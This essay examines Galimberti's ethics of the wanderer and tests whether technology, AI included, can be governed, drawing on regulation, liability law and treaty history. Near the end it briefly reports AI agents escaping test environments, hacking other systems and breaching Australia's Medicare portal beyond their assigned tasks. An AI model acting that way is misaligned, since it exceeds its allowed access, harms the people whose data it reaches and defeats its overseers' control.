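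According to Siliquini-Cinelli, the proposal assumes that technique overruns any limit people set for it and that each person's everyday experience is too particular for technical reasoning to capture. The second premise is why Galimberti thinks there is still room for an ethics. In the extract, he estimates that four fifths of humanity live off the products of technique but do not yet think in its terms. This does not reassure him, because he believes the decisive step has already happened. Yet his ethics depends on such people, since someone who thinks entirely like a functionary would have no use for it.

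The claim that duty comes afterwards is often right as a description. Cars were on the road for decades before governments required seat belts. But Galimberti also says that an ethics of pure process, with no end in view, is the only one possible. That doesn't follow from the fact that ethics usually comes after the technology.

### The wanderer and the traveller

Galimberti explains this ethics by contrasting the wanderer (*viandante*) with the traveller (*viaggiatore*). The traveller wants only to arrive, so he ignores the lands in between and loses more of the journey with each stage that brings him closer. Galimberti thinks both religion and secular planning turn people into travellers, because both treat the present as time spent waiting for the future. The wanderer has no destination. He stays for a night or a day, looks at the sky over that particular country, and moves on. He no longer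 sets out to find a home, love, truth or salvation, but he may come across them as gifts of the landscape.

The contrast between the wanderer and the traveller comes from Nietzsche. Blečić (2024) notes in *Book Review Umberto Galimberti L'etica del viandante* that the book opens with a quotation from *Human, All Too Human*. In that work's aphorism "The Wanderer", Nietzsche says that the free mind is a wanderer and not a traveller to a final destination, because no such destination exists. In the extract, Galimberti also quotes the passage from *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* in which a sailor rejoices that the coast has vanished and his last chain has fallen away. Strangely, Galimberti credits technique with this freedom, because it has cancelled every goal and so left the world open to continual novelty.

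The best argument for walking without a destination is that a goal narrows what people notice. In the 1950s, for example, Michigan State University sprayed the elms on its campus with DDT to kill the beetles that spread Dutch elm disease. Anyone who cared only about the elms would have judged the spraying by whether it saved them, but ornithologists there noticed that the robins were dying.

But people can pursue a goal and still pay attention to other things. Siliquini-Cinelli mentions that Galimberti refers to the nomadic life of St Francis, who owned nothing, walked from town to town and called the sun his brother. Francis also believed in salvation, the destination that Galimberti says makes travellers ignore the places they pass through. So the fault is caring only about arriving, and a person can avoid that without giving up every goal.

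The wanderer is not a drifter, although Galimberti's advice to "abandon oneself to the current of life" sounds a lot like drifting. Heos.it's notice describes the wanderer's path as "tutt'altro che" (anything but) anarchic roaming, because the wanderer takes on the absence of a purpose as a burden. Libreria Coletti prints the same words, so they are probably the publisher's, but the extract supports them. Unlike a drifter, the wanderer has to pay attention, without a plan for judging what matters. He also has to leave places he has grown fond of and do without the belief that providence will make things turn out well.

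His other model is the Ulysses who sets out again, as Tiresias prophesies in the *Odyssey*, rather than the one trying to get home to Ithaca. Above all, Galimberti prefers Dante's Ulysses, who sails beyond the sun into a world without people. Neither is a good fit. In Homer, Tiresias tells Ulysses to make a sacrifice to Poseidon among people who have never seen the sea, and then to go home, where he will grow old. In Dante, Ulysses sails past the Pillars of Hercules, which Hercules set up to warn men to go no further, and drowns with his whole crew. Dante places him in Hell, among those whom Pagani, in *La velleitas. Il viaggio di Ulisse*, identifies as the fraudulent counsellors. Galimberti calls Ulysses a castaway, so he may intend him as a warning as well as a model, but he leaves out the crew Ulysses persuaded to come.

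### Measure, nature and brotherhood

Ulysses is an especially awkward hero because Galimberti first asks the wanderer to show restraint and live *katà métron*, "according to measure". Siliquini-Cinelli traces this to Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in a particular case that no rule settles. Galimberti quotes a passage from the *Nicomachean Ethics* in which Aristotle says that people deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics because navigation is less exact.

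Galimberti returned to the idea in a talk in Brescia on 29 August 2026. According to Giornale di Brescia, he said a culture that puts man at the centre of the universe has become a daily disaster. The Greeks thought people should understand the laws of nature and go along with them. He called this "an ethics of the limit that we have lost", and said that by losing it we have prepared our own ruin.

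This ethics would be hard to recover. The Greeks saw nature as unchangeable, so their limit was meant to protect people, rather than nature, from the results of overreaching. People today can overreach for a long time before they suffer for it, so they would have to choose a restraint that necessity largely imposed on the Greeks.

The standard people judge by would also change. Protagoras said that man is the measure of all things. In Blečić's summary, Galimberti makes the life of the Earth the measure instead, because nature was there before human beings and will outlast them. He thinks that using less technology would not be enough without this move from anthropocentrism to biocentrism. The wanderer crosses the Earth without owning it and values it for itself, not as a stock of resources.

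Brotherhood follows from this, and it extends to all living things and even non-living ones. Among people, it would replace what Galimberti calls the logic of the enemy. He gave an example of that logic in Brescia: when we accept a massacre as a "collateral effect", our thinking, morals and feelings all suffer. He wants schools to teach children from an early age that everyone is equal. He also wants people to give up sovereign states, because the peace that states keep at home leads to war with others. Siliquini-Cinelli adds that the wanderer gives up the notion of "right", since this ethics "hinges not on law, but on experience".

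The argument about states is hasty. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and have fought none since, although both are still states. Something other than the existence of states must explain the difference.

### An illustration: a genetically modified crop

Blečić reports that the book names genetically modified organisms among the dangers of technology but says little about why they are dangerous. The following example does not come from Galimberti.

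Suppose a ministry has to decide whether farmers may plant an oilseed rape that engineers have modified to resist insects. The company promises higher yields and less spraying. A traveller, in Galimberti's sense, would ask how far the crop brings the country towards its target for food production. The wanderer would first ask which insects feed in the fields, whether the rape can cross with the wild turnips growing at the edge, and what happened where farmers planted something similar. He would count harm to the turnips and the insects even if no human noticed it. Since a wanderer must be able to leave a place, he would also ask whether the land would return to its earlier state if farmers stopped growing the crop. He would probably allow the crop in one valley for one season and then check its effects again.

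This is sensible advice, though not very new. European law already requires an environmental risk assessment and the step-by-step release of such plants.

Now suppose the trial ends with mixed results. Farmers have sprayed half as much and there are more bees, but the new gene has turned up in a few wild turnips. Biocentrism gives the ministry reason to care about both the bees and the turnips, but no way to weigh one against the other. Measure means not going too far, but the ministry still has to decide whether this is too far. The decision would be harder still if the crop were a rice that could prevent blindness in children who lack vitamin A. Brotherhood would then count strongly in the crop's favour, and Galimberti doesn't say how much risk to wild plants it could outweigh. Blečić observes that some defenders of these crops think they are good for nature.

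Galimberti might not be troubled by this. Heos.it quotes him as saying that the thoughts to which his ethics leads are "ancora tutti da pensare" (still to be thought), but the ministry has to decide now.

### Blečić's objections

Blečić likes the idea of an ethics that covers the whole Earth, but she asks what will guide people in particular situations once they have rejected every known ethics and its prescriptions. Galimberti's best reply is that practical wisdom can guide them. Judges, for example, decide negligence cases without a complete list of careless acts, by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances.

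Siliquini-Cinelli argues that because law depends on practical wisdom throughout, Galimberti can't do away with law without also doing away with his own model. This claims too much, since people could close the courts and still judge wisely, just as a surgeon who gave up surgery would keep a steady hand. But comparing the judge with the wanderer does show how much help judges get from statutes, earlier decisions and a settled purpose, none of which the wanderer has.

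Aristotle would also have seen a problem with the wanderer's lack of a goal. A few lines after the passage Galimberti quotes, Aristotle says that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Practical wisdom therefore needs an end to work towards, which for Aristotle is a good human life. Galimberti could name the flourishing of life on Earth as the end, and his biocentrism suggests that he already has, but then the wanderer would have a goal, though a very broad one.

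Blečić next objects that a fraternal society is itself a goal. Here Galimberti has a better answer, because brotherhood can be a way of treating whoever one meets. An honest person tells the truth today and needn't be working towards a future in which everybody does. Galimberti lists love among the things the wanderer no longer seeks but may still receive, and brotherhood could easily be added. This answer doesn't cover his politics, though. A plan to educate children differently and dissolve the states of the world has a goal, and the people carrying it out would need to know whether they were getting closer to it, which would make them travellers rather than wanderers.

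Finally, Blečić thinks that abolishing states and nations is unrealistic because it goes against the human need for association. This isn't her strongest point, since people belonged to villages, churches and guilds long before modern states existed. Galimberti could also retreat to a milder claim that she reports, that nations must give up some of their interests just as individuals give up some of their freedom to live in society. This is feasible, since members of the European Union have given up control over trade policy, and many have given up their own currencies. But they did so by treaty, as states, and they set up a court to hold one another to it. The comparison with individuals also suggests a need for enforcement, because people who give up some freedom to live together usually want someone to make sure that their neighbours do the same.

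Siliquini-Cinelli's main objection seems less serious than a further difficulty he mentions only in a footnote. Aristotle thought that laws help to make people good. Galimberti relies on education to produce wanderers, so he would have to explain who will run the schools, and by what authority, once states and their laws have gone.

### Can it prevent irreversible harm?

An ethics that follows technique can still help prevent later harm. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed about a hundred people, many of them children. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, used that law to hold up approval of thalidomide. This limited the drug's harm in the United States, while it caused severe birth defects in thousands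 of children elsewhere.

This works only if there is another occasion to apply the lesson. The law of 1938 did nothing for the people who had died the year before, and adopting a duty later cannot make amends to an extinct species or remove a gene that has spread through a continent's wild plants. If ethics always comes after the effects, it can't prevent the first irreversible harm.

Measure could prevent the harm, because people who keep to a limit stop before it occurs. But this again relies on ethics to keep people from doing what they are able to do, a power Galimberti says it has lost. He has to give up either the claim that ethics can only follow or the hope that his own ethics will prevent such harm. He would do better to give up the claim. That would bring him close to Jonas, whose rule is also to hold back before knowing what will happen. He would then also need a way to restrain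 people who are not wanderers, and law and the state are the obvious means.

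## Can technology be governed after all? The dispute and the case of AI

If law and the state can restrain technique, Galimberti is wrong about how far it has escaped their control. Governments have recently begun to regulate artificial intelligence, which makes AI a good test of his argument, although he developed the argument in the 1990s with other machines in mind.

### What Galimberti has said about AI

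A dated statement by Galimberti on AI is hard to find, but his remarks on related subjects go back much further. In March 2003 he told the newspaper *L'Arena*, in an interview that Borrello (2003) excerpted for the Fondazione Bassetti, that technique is now the subject of history and man is its functionary. In February 2018 he told VareseNews (2018) that if we fill schools with computers and neglect literature, then "buonanotte" (good night). Blečić reports that in *L'etica del viandante* Galimberti argues that no one is still free not to use a computer or a mobile phone, because there is no other way to deal with a bank or the government.

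Galimberti comes closest to the subject of AI in a talk he gave to finance directors. According to Di Lorenzo (2025), in *Compro quindi (non) sono*, he said that technique has a memory for procedures but none for history, so the only future it offers is the same procedures, improved. He was talking about the market, so applying his remark to AI systems that learn from past data is an inference, although the political philosopher Carlo Galli says something similar about AI, which he thinks tends to reproduce the present in the future. The inference is also doubtful, since in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, built on a completely new construction.

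### The case that people are still in control

Blečić objects that people created technology and still control it. She thinks Galimberti portrays it as a Goliath, which leaves individuals feeling helpless. But creating something doesn't guarantee control over it, since drivers create traffic jams and none of them can end one. Her complaint about helplessness is more useful, because people who believe that nobody can stop a technology won't try, and will then seem to have been right.

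Castro objects on more philosophical grounds that if ideas such as freedom and the individual had failed completely, nobody would be left who could understand the failure, and Galimberti could not have written *Psiche e techne*. Galimberti can reply that technique is not yet total, as he concedes on the last two pages, but Castro finds this hard to reconcile with the more than 800 pages before it. If the rule of technique is a matter of degree, Galimberti also has to show how far it has gone, and we can judge that only from particular cases.

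Castro also thinks Galimberti underrates language by treating it as a substitute for action. He argues that speech makes new kinds of action possible, as when a signature turns a piece of paper into a promise. Castro doesn't apply this to politics, but it would also cover treaties, which are promises that states make by signing.

Medicine and biology offer an encouraging precedent. Donatelli (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, democrazia e valori umanistici*, points to the bioethics of the 1970s, which dealt with organ transplants, life support, IVF and recombinant DNA. In his account, people rethought their morality and tied the new techniques to the aims of democratic societies, rather than defending an old morality against a technology out of control.

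Recombinant DNA is the best of these examples. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975, and the American government issued guidelines the next year. The biologists accepted this duty before anyone had been harmed. CNR's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a volume from Italy's national research council, recommends the same approach for AI, with the law setting some limits and researchers' consciences setting the rest. The biologists of 1974 steered the technique without giving it up, but they were a small group, they waited only months, and their research later grew into an industry.

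The Fondazione Bassetti, which promotes responsible innovation, wants to involve many more people in governing technology. In *Responsabilità innovazione e intelligenza artificiale* (Fedriga, 2025), Davide Picca, who teaches digital humanities at Lausanne, says citizens should help set the aims and limits of innovation through co-design, public deliberation and civic audits. The philosopher Alberto Romele wants people to treat AI as something to argue about. He takes this idea from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks democracy needs opponents who accept one another as legitimate.

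Picca and Romele accept much of Galimberti's diagnosis. Picca denies that AI is a neutral tool, and Romele says a few private platforms already control it, whereas public institutions long designed and ran the railways and the energy supply. Their proposals therefore depend on somebody being able to compel the companies, but they don't provide for this. A civic audit achieves little if the company can ignore the result.

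### Can anyone stop a technical process?

According to Blečić, Galimberti lists holes in the ozone layer among the results of technology's power over humans and nature. This example counts strongly against his view that politics cannot steer technology. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to limit CFC production in the Montreal Protocol, which they later tightened into a ban.

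Every country in the United Nations has since joined, and together they have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls. Its scientific panel estimated in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

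Here politicians chose the end and manufacturers had to find the means, which is the order Galimberti says has reversed. He could reply that nobody gave up refrigerators. Chemists supplied substitutes, and the main ones turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the technical fix for one kind of damage caused another. But governments addressed that problem too, by amending the same treaty in 2016 to reduce those gases.

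Nuclear weapons are a better example for him. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025, a fall of more than four fifths. But most of the cuts came after Washington and Moscow stopped treating each other as enemies. Now that they are rivals again, the process has stalled. Their last treaty limiting long-range weapons expired in February 2026 with no successor in place, and the institute estimates that China has been adding about 100 warheads a year. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them all around 1990, but it did so as the wars on its borders were ending.

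Giving up CFCs did not leave a country vulnerable to a rival, because substitutes were available, rich countries helped poor ones pay for them, and treaty members could not trade the chemicals with countries that stayed out. A state that gives up its warheads alone has no such protection. This difference supports the version of Galimberti's argument that rests on rivalry. It counts against the version in which technique escapes control simply because it has grown so large, since the chemical industry was large too.

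AI resembles both CFCs and weapons. Few companies can build the most advanced models, so regulators can identify them, as they could the makers of CFCs. But governments fear falling behind in AI, as they do with weapons. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026) that the American president did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

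Governments have shown that they can intervene. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Officials relied on export law because an executive order that month had set up only a voluntary framework for government access before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The withdrawal is strong evidence against the idea that nobody can stop people from using what they are able to make. But the models came back on 1 July, less than three weeks later, and taking a model off the market doesn't prevent a company from building a better one.

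The European Union has more lasting powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI formally, perhaps before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so doesn't cover such tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can regulate what companies sell more easily than what they do in their laboratories.

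Neither government has yet spent years limiting its companies to less advanced AI than they could build while a rival country was free to keep advancing. If one did, Galimberti would be wrong about the kind of technique where his argument is strongest. A joint limit that rivals could verify would also count against him, because it would remove the pressure that makes holding back dangerous. He would look right if governments kept dropping their limits whenever a competitor came close.

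### Does technique command economics?

Galimberti ranks technique above economics, and Blečić suggests reversing the order. She notes that he describes the faults of capitalism himself, yet treats it as subordinate to technology. His talk to the finance directors gives her some support. He told them that a rebellion needs a master and that people today have only an abstract opponent, "il mercato" (the market). According to Di Lorenzo's report, he also said that capitalism has to create needs and keep people unhappy, because happy people don't consume. Technique appears in the talk mainly as the way of thinking that makes this situation impossible to leave.

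Galli's book *Tecnica* develops the alternative. Demichelis (2025), in *Carlo Galli e il controllo della tecnica*, quotes him as saying that technique has no cure because it isn't an illness. It is productive work aimed at something useful, and people can only try to understand and manage it. Galli doesn't consider it neutral, arguing that it strengthens power and profit and makes irrational ends look rational. He calls the digital revolution a revolution from above, in which oligarchies keep the benefits and spread the risks over everyone else. Politics therefore has to break free of technique and think about ends again.

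This is more hopeful than Galimberti's view, because oligarchs are identifiable people. Voters can tax them, break up their companies or refuse them planning permission. Demichelis himself goes too far when he says people in a democracy can decide about almost everything except science, technique and industry. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict the data centres that AI runs on. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026), the industry lost almost all of them.

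The finances of AI companies also suggest that AI development still depends on money. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record. A company that needs this much outside money depends on investors expecting a profit. If they lost confidence, it would have to train fewer or smaller models, even if its researchers wanted to continue.

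Yet profit can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union built its bombs and Sputnik without any capitalists. Reversing Galimberti's order so that profit drives technique, as Blečić suggests, would leave out another cause, which is that a state afraid of its rivals will pay for technique that earns nothing. The decisive motive is then political, rather than profit or technique itself, even if the politicians feel they have no choice.

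Galimberti predicts that techno-science will soon free itself from economics. One could also extend this prediction to AI systems that do AI research, though this is again an inference, not his own claim. Such systems might need fewer researchers, but somebody would still have to pay for their chips and electricity.

The dispute is hard to settle while AI attracts investment, because an investor hoping for distant profits behaves much like someone who wants more powerful technology for its own sake. A long slump would provide better evidence. If the money ran out and development slowed as a result, that would support Blečić's view. If governments kept development going because they feared one another, rivalry between states would be the better explanation. Galimberti's account would fit best if companies kept putting capability first after both profit and security had stopped giving them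 a reason to, though it is difficult to see how they would fund that for long.

### Who answers for harm that nobody intended?

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

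If nobody at OpenAI meant this to happen, it is the sort of harm that Galimberti thinks nobody answers for. Galimberti doesn't make this comparison himself, but an AI agent could be called the perfect functionary, since it carries out tasks and cannot answer for their purpose. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because an agent that breaks into a health portal has gone well beyond its assigned tasks.

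The law has long held people responsible for harm they did not intend. In 1868 the House of Lords made an English mill owner pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. The court thought that because he had brought something dangerous onto his land, he should pay for the damage if it escaped. An AI agent can be compared to that water at least as easily as to a disobedient employee.

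The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies similar reasoning to software, including AI. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove the defect or that it caused the damage, a court can presume either or both when they are likely enough. This answers part of Galimberti's worry, because a victim can win without finding anyone who intended the harm or can fully explain it.

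The directive has gaps, and Galimberti would probably point to the one for unforeseeable defects. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence, but where they keep it, the victim bears the loss. The directive also covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not a breach of privacy by itself. If the Medicare breach had happened in Europe and only exposed people's records, the victims would have needed to use data protection law instead. In the United States, a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but it is not yet law, as Transformer noted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

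Galimberti could reply that paying for harm isn't the same as taking responsibility for it. A company may insure itself, add the premium to its prices and never ask whether it should be doing the work. Liability would then be one more function of the apparatus. But liability can still change what a company does. In the United States, employers pay for most injuries at work whoever is at fault, and the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would be at least a fifth higher without that system. It gave employers a reason to make the work safer, even if it didn't make them more conscientious.

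For AI, the best evidence will be how companies respond after they have had to pay for harm. If they restrict what their agents can access, or withdraw the ones they can't control, the law will have restored some responsibility for results that nobody intended. If they only buy more insurance, Galimberti's description of them will be fairly accurate. Liability also works poorly when a harm is too large for any company to pay for, so governments would have to act before such a harm occurred.
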